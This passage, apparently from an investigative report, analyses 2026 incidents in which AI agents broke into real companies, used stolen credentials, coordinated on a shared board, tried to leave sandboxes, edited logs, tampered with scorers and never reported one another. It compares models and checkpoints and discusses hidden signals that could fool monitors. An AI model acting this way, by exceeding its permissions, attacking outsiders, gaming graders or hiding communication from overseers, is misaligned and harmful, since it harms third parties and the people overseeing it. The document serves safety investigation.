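In one case, an agent dropped a plan because another agent on the board objected. The first agent had gained access to someone's email credentials and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked the other agents for consent, and one vetoed the plan as social engineering. The agent that objected appears to be the same one that had found the Hugging Face credentials. If so, it objected to deceiving a person but not to breaking into a company.

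None of the agents tried to alert a human. In the few cases where an agent considered it, it decided that reporting was not its job or that it had no way to do so. Some agents raised the problem on the message board instead.

None of the 700 attackers reported the others. If each had decided independently whether to report, this would put the reporting rate below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. But their decisions were not independent, and none had an obvious way to reach a person, so the rate might be higher for agents with a reporting button. Even so, a developer can't assume that one instance among hundreds will report the others.

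### Tracing messages to their writers

The message board showed what agents had posted but did not reliably show who had posted it, so the investigators had AI analysts search the transcripts for the action that created each message. They also looked for agents that had read the message and checked how much each had changed its plans as a result, because an agent that read an assignment and carried on as before was not following orders.

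By linking writers to readers in this way, the investigators could trace an assignment from the coordinator through an intermediary to the agent that did the work. In nine of 30 randomly chosen runs, the agent had received work that originated with the coordinator. With a sample that small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%, but even 15% would mean that one agent had influenced a large part of the group.

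The investigators used the same method to check whether they had the right transcripts. They drew 100 random messages, leaving out pieces of files, and searched for the writer of each. They found the exact action for 93 messages. For another six, they found the agent responsible but not the action, mostly because part of its transcript was missing. They could not trace the remaining message.

Wijk and colleagues concluded from this that the agents in their dataset had produced well over 95% of the board's activity. The sample supports this conclusion, because if agents outside the dataset had written 5% of the messages, a sample of 100 would contain at most one of their messages only about 4% of the time.

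An earlier check shows how much such results depend on the search. Of 15 sampled messages about the attack, the investigators could trace only three to the smaller set of transcripts they had then. A more detailed search by OpenAI traced six to the same set, so the set was more complete than the first result had suggested.

### What stayed outside the data

The sample of 100 messages came from the main board, so it doesn't cover agents that communicated only elsewhere. A different part of the software store had an active board five hours before the main one began. Agents also passed files to each other through an outside service and through datasets on Hugging Face.

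OpenAI estimates that the main board contained at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that agents sent through the store during the period. No such figure exists for channels outside the store, but the investigators searched all their transcripts for such channels and concluded that they probably carried a small minority of the relevant communication.

That search missed at least one channel. A separate search for agents trying to delete messages found agents communicating through another feature of the store. This does not overturn the investigators' conclusion about the volume of messages, but it shows that a search of every transcript could still miss a channel that agents were using.

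The scale of the clean-up is another reason for caution. OpenAI says that on July 20 it disabled 311 sections of the store used for message-board communication, but the investigators' copy came from one main section. Some of the others may date from after July 13, when the investigation period ended. The investigators saw signs that a later group of agents had rediscovered the main board and adopted its signature system, but they did not follow this up.

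### The same model alone and in company

Anthropic found no coordination between agents in the seven runs from its incidents, but each run involved a single instance working in isolation. The finding is good evidence about those runs, because their transcripts are available and contain no known exchanges between agents. It is much weaker evidence about what Claude would do if it could reach other instances.

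Instances of Mythos 5 had an opportunity to act together in AISI's tests because the institute ran many copies of the same challenge at once, all with access to the public internet. According to AISI, one agent left public messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, offering to work with other agents on the challenge. It also left instructions for reusing the accounts that later agents took over.

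Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, an account of AISI's technical report, describes how an agent exposed an access token, which works like a password, in a public file. Agents in separate runs found the token, took control of the same GitHub account and used a shared project there as a message board. In another account of the report, the security company NeuralTrust reports that some of these agents thought they had found a competitor's account, while others recognised another instance of themselves. One agent wrote informal ground rules for sharing the account.

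The accounts differ on whether the first agent meant to share its token. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* says the agent exposed it deliberately so that other agents could find it, while NeuralTrust says the leak was part of the agent's own technical set-up. If the leak was deliberate, the model was seeking allies before it knew of any; otherwise, the cooperation began with the agents that found the token. Either way, the agent later issued an open invitation, so Mythos 5 was willing to cooperate with other instances at least under these conditions.

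The AISI case also shows why separate runs may not be independent evidence. If an agent in one of the ten runs with unsanctioned actions acted only because it had found another agent's account, those two runs do not show that the model would misbehave twice without that influence. To estimate how often the model misbehaves on its own, investigators would have to exclude every run in which an agent found traces of another run, or repeat the test with each instance fully isolated.

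### Copies that act alike

Separate copies of a model can act very similarly. In four of Anthropic's seven runs, an instance of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, and Anthropic could find no contact between the instances. This probably happened because all four had the same task and the same misleading company name.

The OpenAI agents also sometimes repeated each other's ideas without copying. On July 9, one agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea while struggling with the number of messages. Wijk and colleagues think it did so independently. Several hours after that, a third agent looked at a mailbox that had existed for seven minutes and made its own, explaining in its chain of thought that it was adopting the convention. The investigators could tell invention from copying because they knew what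 each agent had read beforehand.

An agent's own account of events may get this wrong. Messages from the founder of the main board prompted other agents to start messaging, but the founder thought that many of them had discovered messaging at the same time as it had. An investigator who relied on the founder's reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the agents had started independently.

Similar behaviour alone does not show that instances coordinated, but instances could coordinate without communicating. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate, and many chose the information booth at Grand Central Station because they expected the other person to choose it too. Instances of one model could do this more easily than people, since each can estimate what the others will do by considering what it would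 do itself.

Researchers could test for this by giving isolated instances several equally good options. If an instance picks option *i* with probability *p*<sub>i</sub>, two instances match with probability

*M* = Σ *p*<sub>i</sub>²

Let *M* be the probability that two instances choose the same option. With ten options and no preference between them, *M* is 10%. Suppose researchers then tell each instance that it will succeed only if another copy makes the same choice. If 90% of instances now pick the same option, *M* rises to at least 81%, even though the instances haven't communicated. If *M* had already been 81% before the researchers told them this, the matching choices would have reflected only a shared habit.

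The same comparison would work for harmful behaviour. If instances misbehave no more often when told other copies face the same choice, they are probably acting alike because of common training. An increase would mean they take the others into account, so tests of one instance at a time would underestimate the danger of running thousands together. The OpenAI board doesn't show which is true, because the agents there were in contact.

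### Signals hidden in ordinary text

In 1983 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons illustrated the problem of hidden signals with two prisoners who want to plan an escape but may exchange letters only if a warden reads them. They have to make the plan in letters that look innocent. An AI monitor that reads messages between agents is in the warden's position.

A message can carry a hidden signal wherever its writer can choose between equally suitable wordings. Each choice between two options carries one bit of information, so 20 choices can distinguish 2²⁰, or about a million, possible meanings. The writer and reader also need to share a code. Two people would have to agree on one beforehand, but two instances with the same weights might each work out which code the other would choose. Experiments would have to test whether a particular model can do this reliably.

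The OpenAI agents wrote openly on the board about cheating and stolen credentials, so they had little need to hide their messages from people. Many of the messages were still hard for outsiders to understand because they were strings of abbreviations, yet other agents often seemed to understand them at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest that agents running on the same or similar models, with similar tasks, already shared the context that outsiders lacked. If so, people may miss part of what agents tell each other even when the agents aren't using a secret code or trying to hide anything.

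The investigators also checked about 18.8 million entries in the store that lacked the marker agents used for messages. Working with an OpenAI researcher, they concluded from a sample that these entries did not look like intentional communication. This was a sensible check for open messages in unexpected places, but it could not rule out hidden signals, which are designed not to look like communication.

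A better test would reword messages without changing their meaning. Researchers could have one instance advise another on a task, with an unrelated model rewording the advice before it arrives. If success falls from 80% to 50%, the original wording may have carried a hidden code, or the rewording may have made the advice less clear. To separate these effects, researchers would repeat the test with a recipient model from a different developer, which is unlikely to know the code. If that model's success falls only from 70% to 65%, poor rewording probably explains about five points of the original 30-point drop, leaving 25 unexplained.

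This test would miss a signal that depends on meaning. For example, an agent could signal by choosing which of several true facts to mention, and a faithful rewording would keep that choice. Investigators could check whether the receiving agent's later actions follow from the facts themselves or only from which facts the writer selected.

### What a search that finds nothing is worth

When investigators report no coordination, the value of that result depends on where they looked. Let *c* be the chance that coordinating instances would have used a channel the investigators searched, and *d* the chance that a search of that channel would have found them. If the search raises no false alarms, finding nothing changes the odds of coordination as follows:

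odds after = odds before × (1 − *cd*)

Suppose that investigators start with a 20% suspicion of coordination.

| Channel was among those searched (*c*) | Search would have caught it (*d*) | Suspicion after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 12.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 11.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 18.5% |

Searching the same channels more thoroughly soon adds little. When *c* is 0.5, even a perfect search lowers the suspicion only from 12.1% to 11.1%, while adding channels could lower it much further. If the instances are trying to avoid detection, *c* may be very low, because they would prefer channels they expect nobody to check.

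Investigators can roughly estimate how many channels they have missed by comparing the results of two different searches. Suppose one search finds six channels and another finds three, two of which the first also found. If the searches are independent, the first probably found about two thirds of all channels, because it found two of the second's three. That makes the estimated total nine, and the investigators have found seven, so about two remain. The true number may be higher, because the easiest channels to find tend to appear in both searches.

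In the OpenAI case, investigators had a copy of the main board and nearly all the transcripts of the agents that used it, so their finding that most communication took place there is fairly strong for July 7 to 13. Anthropic's finding about open coordination is strong within seven isolated runs. Neither investigation reported a test for hidden signals, or for whether instances act differently when they expect other copies to do the same, so the results should barely change how strongly we suspect either one.

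## Whether other models and checkpoints share the disposition

When a developer withdraws a caught model, its siblings usually stay in use. Only approved organisations could use Mythos 5, but iTnews describes Claude Fable 5 as its generally available sibling. The two are so similar that Anthropic's system card, published before the incidents, applied Mythos 5's agentic safety results to Fable 5 "by extension". If that inference is sound, evidence of misalignment in Mythos 5 may also apply to Fable 5.

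### How models come to share a disposition

Sibling models inherit habits from their shared base model, and they can learn the same cheat if they train in the same faulty environment. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its RL environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems such as broken tasks and exploitable scoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings, which kept flawed environments in training longer.

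A model can also pick up a disposition from transcripts that another copy wrote. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) built test models this way in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They told the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to act on behalf of one party, such as the user or the automatic grader, and kept the transcripts in which it did. They then removed the instruction, rewrote the reasoning to match, and trained the model on the results. The trained model tended to favour that party without being told to, though the version trained to favour users learned this less well.

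Training can even spread a habit that it never rewards. If overconfident answers happen to be correct more often, rewarding correct answers also makes the model more overconfident. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread through a population. In a simplified form, if a share *p* of a model's outputs has the trait, one round of training changes that share by

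Δ*p* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*w*₁ − *w*₀) / *w̄*

where *w*₁ is the average weight that training gives to outputs with the trait, *w*₀ is the average for outputs without it, and *w̄* is the average for all outputs.

If training gives outputs with the trait 10% more weight, one round raises their share by about 2.4 percentage points in a model where half of outputs have the trait, but by only about 0.1 points where 1% do. Two sibling models could therefore train in identical environments and end up with very different levels of the trait because one started with more of it. The trait could even grow in a model where it accompanies good work and shrink in one where it accompanies poor work. In the paper's simulations, which all used the same reward function, the trait grew or shrank depending on how it correlated with the quality of the model's actions.

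Models with no common ancestor can also share a disposition. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) says OpenAI reported that its models, which had internet access by mistake, broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional company in their exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 had done nearly the same thing. The two companies train their models separately, so the shared behavior more likely came from the situation itself, or from the way both companies train agents to persist.

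### Counting incidents across seven models

The simplest way to compare models is to give them all the same test. AISI's July challenge happened to do this with seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. But The Hacker News points out in *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) that these are counts, not rates. If AISI had run Mythos 5 a hundred times and Sol twelve times, the same counts would mean the two models misbehaved about equally often.

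The actual numbers of runs were closer. AISI also reports that both of Sol's actions came from a single run, so the other nine of the ten affected runs were Mythos 5's.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If Mythos 5 and Sol were equally prone to this behaviour and every run were independent, the chance of Sol having so few of the affected runs would be only about 2%. But the runs were not independent, because some Mythos 5 agents found accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. If four of the nine affected Mythos 5 runs went wrong only for that reason, excluding them leaves Mythos 5 with five affected runs in 39, and the chance rises to about 13%.

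The conditions may also have differed between models. AISI was comparing two versions of the challenge, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the permitted scope. Mythos 5 would look worse if it had more of those runs. The table gives reason to suspect that Mythos 5 is unusually prone to such actions, but doesn't establish that it is.

It is even weaker evidence about any one of the five other models, which AISI did not name. They had about nine runs each on average, and a model as prone to unsanctioned actions as Mythos 5 would get through nine runs without one about 12% of the time. Together, the five models' 44 runs without an unsanctioned action do show that they can't all be as prone as Mythos 5.

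### Continuing another model's transcript

To compare models from the same starting point, Anthropic replayed the transcripts of its three main incidents with nine Claude models. Each model wrote the next turn, starting just before the original model did something harmful. The table gives the approximate share of replays in which the model did not go ahead with the harmful action.

| Model writing the next turn | Mythos 5 transcript | Research model transcript | Opus 4.7 transcript |
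|---|---|---|---|
| The original model | 23% | Near 0% | 17% |
| Opus 4.8 | 80% | 22–27% | 47–49% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | Near 0% | 47–49% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 85% | 75% | 82% |

Mythos 5.1, the newest model, held back most of the time in all three. Opus 5 never went ahead with the malicious package, but it almost always went ahead with the attack on the research model's network neighbours, slightly more often than the research model did. Two older models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, held back about 85% of the time at that point. An investigator testing Opus 5 would therefore have cleared it using only the Mythos 5 transcript, but found no improvement using only the research model's transcript.

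We should therefore be wary of treating willingness to attack outsiders as a single trait that models have to different degrees. In the Mythos 5 transcript, the model had to commit to publishing malware. In the research model's transcript, the model had already persuaded itself that the neighbouring machines were targets for other contestants. Opus 5 may be good at refusing steps like publishing malware but bad at questioning beliefs like the one about the neighbouring machines.

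The original models do badly partly because of how Anthropic chose the transcripts. It picked moments after which a particular model had gone on to do harm, and that model is likely to do so again from the same point. None of the moments came from a run in which Opus 5 had done harm. A model may also be influenced more by its own style of reasoning than by another model's, which would make the other models look more cautious than they are.

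The models looked better in their answers about the transcripts than in their behavior. When researchers asked just after the harmful step whether the reasoning had been biased, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 said yes nearly every time, while Mythos 5 said yes about 23% of the time on its own transcript. But Opus 5 also said yes about the research model's transcript, where it had almost always taken the harmful step. Admitting a bias is easier when another model did the reasoning, and evidently it doesn't stop a model from acting on that bias.

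Anthropic also replayed the moment when the research model recognised a real company and stopped. Mythos 5.1 stopped within the next ten actions in about 14% of replays, compared with 5.5% for the research model and under 1% for Mythos 5. The other six models never stopped. So Mythos 5.1 is much better at not starting an attack than at stopping one already under way, at least when another model started it. That could matter when one agent takes over an unfinished job from another.

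Except in this last experiment, the replays cover only one turn, so they could miss a model that pauses for a turn and attacks on the next. They also make each model continue from actions it might never have taken. Anthropic warns that the results do not reliably show how often the newer models would misbehave from a fresh start.

AISI reduced the second problem by replacing the long transcript with a standard summary of what the agent had done so far. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, researchers then either let the model carry on or asked it whether attacking would be harmful. A summary contains far less of the original model's reasoning, and researchers can edit one fact in it without changing hundreds of earlier actions to match. However, the model still reads that it has already taken steps toward an attack.

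*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used this design and found that Mythos 5 was particularly prone to attack people it admitted it would harm, but that other models from several developers gave similar results. Kumari reports that, in simulation, some of these other models also carried out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain. When Anthropic replayed the AISI incident, it had found a wide gap between Mythos 5 and three other models. That gap is consistent with Järviniemi and Souly's results if many models have the disposition weakly and Mythos 5 has it strongly.

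### Recreating the situation from the start

Researchers have to run a model from the beginning of a scenario to find out whether it would attempt something harmful on its own. Anthropic built three scenarios for this. In each, an AI model called the auditor simulates the tested model's environment, writing the messages from people and making up the results of commands.

The first scenario is a faulty capture-the-flag task whose only solution lies outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious such as a package with a hidden back door, deceived a person, or broke into an outsider's system. The second scenario involves software engineering, data and machine-learning work, and running servers. The model can't finish the work without probing or crossing the boundary of its *sandbox*, the closed-off environment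 it is supposed to stay in. The third scenario is a simplified version of the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face.

| Model | Severe harm in the capture-the-flag task | Tried to leave the sandbox | Attacked the simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
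| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 variant trained to reward hack | Not reported | Not reported | 38% |

Mythos 5's figure in the first column, 82%, is far from the others. Anthropic reports the capture-the-flag results out of 150 runs per model. With that many runs, chance alone could move a figure near 30% by about seven points either way. That is enough to explain the difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, but not the gap between those two models and Mythos 5.

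The newer models improve on Mythos 5, as Anthropic says, but they are no better than Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7. The column therefore looks less like steady progress than like one bad model in a group that mostly does severe harm in a fifth to two fifths of runs. Mythos 5's result is also much worse than Anthropic expected. Before release, Anthropic rated the model's behaviour in tests as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. That rating was an average over many situations, and none of them was a hacking exercise with mixed signs of whether it was real and no solution within its scope.

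The pattern is different in the sandbox column. Anthropic's text describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave, but its figures put Sonnet 4.6 higher, and Opus 4.6 is close behind. The disposition to leave was widespread in the older models and has mostly faded in the newer ones. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox but still did severe harm in a third of the capture-the-flag runs, so whatever stopped the escape attempts did not also stop the severe harm.

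Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The sandbox results weaken that reassurance, because nobody had asked for an attack there either. There are also a few signs of related behaviour in other settings. Anthropic mentions a business test in which Fable 5 persuaded itself to fix prices after calling the practice unethical. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) reports that the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, asked to create and carry out examples of using web pages, found a page about an unsolved murder and sent the police a made-up tip, which was treated as spam. These cases are too few and too different to establish a common disposition, but they make it unlikely that hacking tasks are the only trigger.

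In the Hugging Face scenario, the model has a task it can't complete honestly. It can find a message board where other agents have left notes on how to carry out the attack. Anthropic kept the exploits simple so the test would measure willingness, not skill. None of the eight production models, including Mythos 5, carried out the attack. A variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on exploitable environments carried it out in 38% of runs.

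The absence of attacks by the production models is only partly reassuring. The error bar on the 38% runs from roughly 26% to 52%, which suggests about 50 runs. If each production model had a similar number, a model with a true attack rate of up to about 6% could still have produced no attacks. The scenario also told the models that exploiting an unrelated weakness would not count, and explicit limits of that kind had restrained Claude models in the replays. The test included only Claude models, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI's research model and its siblings share the disposition that produced the real attack.

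### Rare overall, common when triggered

The six harmful runs in 141,006 from Anthropic's first search are compatible with severe harm in 82% of Mythos 5's recreated runs, provided that few runs contain the trigger, meaning the circumstances that prompt the behaviour:

overall rate = share of runs with the trigger × rate of harm when the trigger is present

If the rate of harm with the trigger present is 0.82, an overall rate of one in 23,500 implies that about one run in 19,000 had the trigger. That is believable, because a harmful run needed an unintended internet connection, a stalled task, and a plausible target within reach, and few runs would have had all three.

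The recreated test gives a strong reason to think the disposition depends on the circumstances, even if 82% is far from the exact figure. If every run had the same tiny, random chance of going wrong, the overall rate would be the same, but recreating the circumstances would have made no difference, and Mythos 5 would almost never have done harm in 150 runs.

The arithmetic is rough because the six runs involved several models, including four runs of Opus 4.7 and only one of Mythos 5. A proper estimate would count each model's runs separately and use a trigger defined in advance.

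For a developer, the conditional rate is usually the more useful of the two, because the frequency of the trigger changes with the work. At one trigger in 19,000 runs, a million runs of a model with an 82% conditional rate would produce about 43 harmful ones. If the same model moved to work in which one run in 100 had the trigger, a million runs would produce about 8,200. Even with a lower conditional rate of 33%, Mythos 5.1 would produce more harmful runs than Mythos 5 if its users gave it work in which the trigger came up three times as often.

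### How far to trust the recreated tests

The auditor tries to bring out misaligned behaviour, so the rates in the table are probably higher than an ordinary faulty task would produce. It also adapts to each model, and if it is better at bringing out this behaviour in one model than another, the result will look like a difference in disposition. For this reason, Anthropic does not draw fine distinctions between models from the results.

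A harder problem is that the models often say, correctly, that the tests are simulations. In every run where a Claude model did severe harm, it had said that something about the situation was fake. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but decided the people were bots or actors. In the real incidents, the models were wrong to think the situation was fake.

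The rate of severe harm depends on how often a model decides the situation is fake and how often it does harm once it has decided this. A rate of 33% could come from a model that decides this 40% of the time and then nearly always attacks, or from one that decides it 90% of the time and attacks in about a third of those runs. The first model would be fairly safe in a convincing environment, while the second would be dangerous wherever it misjudged its surroundings. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 do better than Mythos 5 on both measures, which is encouraging, but it does not give the separate figures.

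Awareness of a simulation could distort the comparison in either direction. A model may do things it would never do to real people, which makes it look worse than it is, or it may realise it is being examined and behave better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they are aware of being evaluated. If awareness explains much of the improvement, the newer models may share more of Mythos 5's disposition than their scores suggest.

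Investigators could partly separate a model's disposition from the effects of an unconvincing simulation by showing fresh instances the simulated outputs, asking how realistic they look, and then comparing the models only on the most convincing runs. If Mythos 5.1 did harm in 33% of all runs but only 5% of the convincing ones, its high score would mostly reflect a poor simulation. If the rate stayed at 33%, the quality of the simulation would explain little of the harm. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model reasons that nothing is real. That seems right after the PyPI incident, in which Mythos 5 reasoned the same way while acting against real systems.

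Comparisons between developers are also weak because they often rest on few runs. Exame describes a 2026 study in which Gemini 3.1 Pro made unauthorised changes in 19 of 20 runs of a research scenario and hid them in 11. The study's researchers warned that 20 runs per model, in scenarios selected to find failures, can't support a general safety ranking. A model with no failures in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of about 14%.

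### Checkpoints from the same training run

Checkpoints allow a closer comparison than separate models because they share almost everything except the training between them. Anthropic built 12 scenarios that tend to provoke biased reasoning and ran each one five times per checkpoint. An AI grader scored the reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is the most aligned.

Opus 5 averaged about 4.4 early in RL, 1.9 in the middle and 1.7 near the end. Mythos 5.1 scored about 1.9 early on and 1.6 by the middle, then stayed there. The two finished with similar scores, but RL appears to account for most of Opus 5's improvement, while Mythos 5.1 reasoned fairly well from the first checkpoint tested. Mythos 5.1 probably developed this disposition earlier, perhaps in its base model or in the first part of RL.

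The finished Mythos 5 averaged about 4 for biased reasoning, where a higher score means more bias. Mythos Preview scored 2.4, and most of the older production models scored between 4.5 and 5.9. The older models that scored higher than Mythos 5 and also took the recreated capture-the-flag task did severe harm much less often than Mythos 5, so a high score doesn't predict severe harm by itself. Mythos 5 may be more willing to act on its excuses, or it may be more capable of turning them into a working plan.

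Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first version's training included a few early *alignment environments*. In a typical one, researchers take an ordinary task, make it impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle, and reward the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get round the obstacle. Anthropic was unsure of the environments' quality and worried that they made the model lazy. It left them out of the second version's training, which also penalised the model for asking the user unnecessary questions.

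The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it as Mythos 5. Anthropic now calls leaving out the environments a mistake. It no longer thinks they were particularly responsible for the laziness, and it believes leaving them out probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

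A later experiment supports this. Researchers trained a new branch from a checkpoint midway through Mythos 5's RL, where the average score was 5.2, using a wider range of alignment environments. The new branch scored 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the final Mythos 5. Both started from the same checkpoint, so differences in the base model or early training can't explain the gap.

The new branch was trained with more alignment environments than Anthropic had at the time, so it does not replicate the abandoned first version. It shows what better training could have achieved, but not how much harm the decision to release the second version caused. The reported comparison also covers biased reasoning in 12 scenarios. We would learn more about the incident from the branch's rate of severe harm in the capture-the-flag task, where the final model reached 82%.

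### Reward-seeking over the course of o3's training

A different disposition grew stronger during another training run, in which OpenAI's o3 had RL for capabilities but no safety training. Højmark and colleagues studied four checkpoints from this run to find out whether the model did what users and developers wanted or what it expected the grader to reward. In normal training, the two usually call for the same behaviour, so the researchers had to create situations where they called for different behaviour.

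The researchers trained two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, using a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers instilled these beliefs through training rather than a prompt because a model might disbelieve a strange claim in a prompt or recognise it as a test.

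Each copy then faced a coding task that it could not finish without a certain editing tool, which it had to promise a supervisor not to use. The early checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded completion and 24% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, a gap of 16 percentage points. For the late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, a gap of 78 points.

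Percentages near 0 or 100 have little room to move, so for most of their tests the researchers compared log-odds instead:

Δ = ln(*r*₁ / (1 − *r*₁)) − ln(*r*₂ / (1 − *r*₂))

*r*₁ is how often the model shows a behaviour when it thinks the grader favours that behaviour, and *r*₂ is how often it does so when it thinks the grader opposes it. For the promises, Δ is about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one.

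The researchers also tested harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the late checkpoint sided with the grader more than the early one did, whether the grader conflicted with the user, the leadership or a fictional European law. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed little, so a general increase in responsiveness to the documents does not explain the rise. The rise was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. It comes from a single training run, and the checkpoints lacked the safety training of a released model.

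Even so, the result undermines the assumption that going back to an earlier checkpoint after an incident will be safer. An earlier checkpoint would have been better for o3's reward-seeking but much worse for Opus 5's biased reasoning. A developer has to test the particular disposition at several checkpoints to know whether going back would help.

If OpenAI decrypted the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, investigators could use the same method to check whether its behaviour changes with its beliefs about the automatic scorer, and at which stage of training this began. They could also check sibling models that are still in use.

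### Why Anthropic found no single cause

Anthropic looked for environments that had taught Mythos 5 to reason in a biased way. If RL had been rewarding biased reasoning, it should have become more common as training went on. Mild forms appeared in about 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in RL and 2.0% near the end. In Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the rate stayed at around 2.5%. The rate did not clearly rise in any of the five models Anthropic examined.

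The mild forms also did not resemble the incident very closely. In the most common form, which made up 42% of the flagged episodes in Mythos 5's training, the model argued that the tests would not check for a violation. It used the excuse that nothing was real in only 0.5% of those episodes. A separate scan found reckless or dishonest acts justified by that excuse in about 0.025% of all Mythos 5's training episodes, mainly in computer tasks whose intended solution was broken. In those kinds of task, the rate fell from about 0.65% early in training to 0.14% near the end.

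Across the models, mild bias in training did not reliably correspond to severe bias in testing. The early figure for Mythos 5 was far higher than any other checkpoint's in the comparison, so it is reasonable to suspect these tasks. But Opus 5 behaves much better than Mythos 5, even though its late figure was higher, at 0.21%. Anthropic also changed the mix of environments from one model to the next, so any two models differ in many ways at once, and it did not measure biased reasoning closely while training them.

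The average rate of excuses can fall even if some training environments reward them. If training discouraged excuses in a thousand environments and rewarded them in five, the overall rate would fall while the model learned when excuses are rewarded. The scans also depend partly on what models write in their chains of thought. Anthropic discovered in the spring that it had accidentally trained on the chain of thought in a fraction of its runs, which can teach a model to hide its reasoning. If any of the models compared here were affected, part of the decline could be concealment.

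The model may have come to believe that everything is simulated without being rewarded for it. Nearly everything a model encounters in RL is a simulation, so a model that assumes this is almost always right. If 999 of every 1,000 environments it has seen were simulated, evidence that is 100 times more likely in a real system would still leave odds of about ten to one in favour of a simulation. This can't be the whole explanation, because fresh instances of Mythos 5 recognised most of the evidence as real when they saw it out of context. But it might explain why the model used this particular excuse when it needed one.

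The evidence that reward hacking causes some of the other behaviour is firmer, because Anthropic tested it by experiment. Researchers trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or that reviewers had found to be exploitable. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems, tampered with its own reward, and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The model had misbehaved less before this training. Training on exploitable environments, at least in this concentration, is therefore enough to produce a broad disposition to do harm for the sake of a score.

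That does not show that they caused the incidents. Unlike the variant, Mythos 5 did not attack the simulated Hugging Face, and a far smaller share of the tasks in its production training were exploitable. The effect also varies between models. When Højmark and colleagues tested two open-weight models that other researchers had trained to reward hack, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason its models differ in the sandbox scenario, but says it has not confirmed this.

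Leaving out the alignment environments also helps explain why the habit remained, but it did not create the habit. The midway checkpoint, taken before the two branches separated, already scored 5.2, so the habit was there before Anthropic's choice about the environments could affect it. To find the source, researchers would have to train more branches from earlier checkpoints, leaving out one suspect group of environments each time. This would be expensive, and it may not identify a single source if several groups each contribute a little.

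The search is easier when staff notice a habit as it forms. In February 2026, Mythos Preview began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had learned to do this in training environments that did mention one. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the habit appeared, and changed the environments before continuing.

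## Attack plans the model never carried out

When a developer stops a model it has caught, the model may have been partway through something worse than anything it had done so far, or it may have considered something worse and decided against it. Investigators need to know which, because another instance given the same chance is likely to pursue a plan that was only interrupted.

### Four kinds of unexecuted plan

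A model can consider a harmful plan and drop it, prepare one and run out of time, or try one and fail. It may also be disposed to form a harmful plan only under conditions it has not yet encountered.

| Kind of plan | Example from 2026 | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Considered and dropped | An OpenAI agent set up a script to tamper with the scorer, then deleted it | The agent's own estimate of the risk |
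| Prepared but cut short | Mythos 5 was working on a further malicious package | The session timed out |
| Tried without success | OpenAI agents edited logs of their own actions | The logs were not the record that OpenAI kept |
| Dependent on unmet conditions | Anthropic's research model attacked outsiders only after losing its assigned target | For the first 24 hours, the target was still there |

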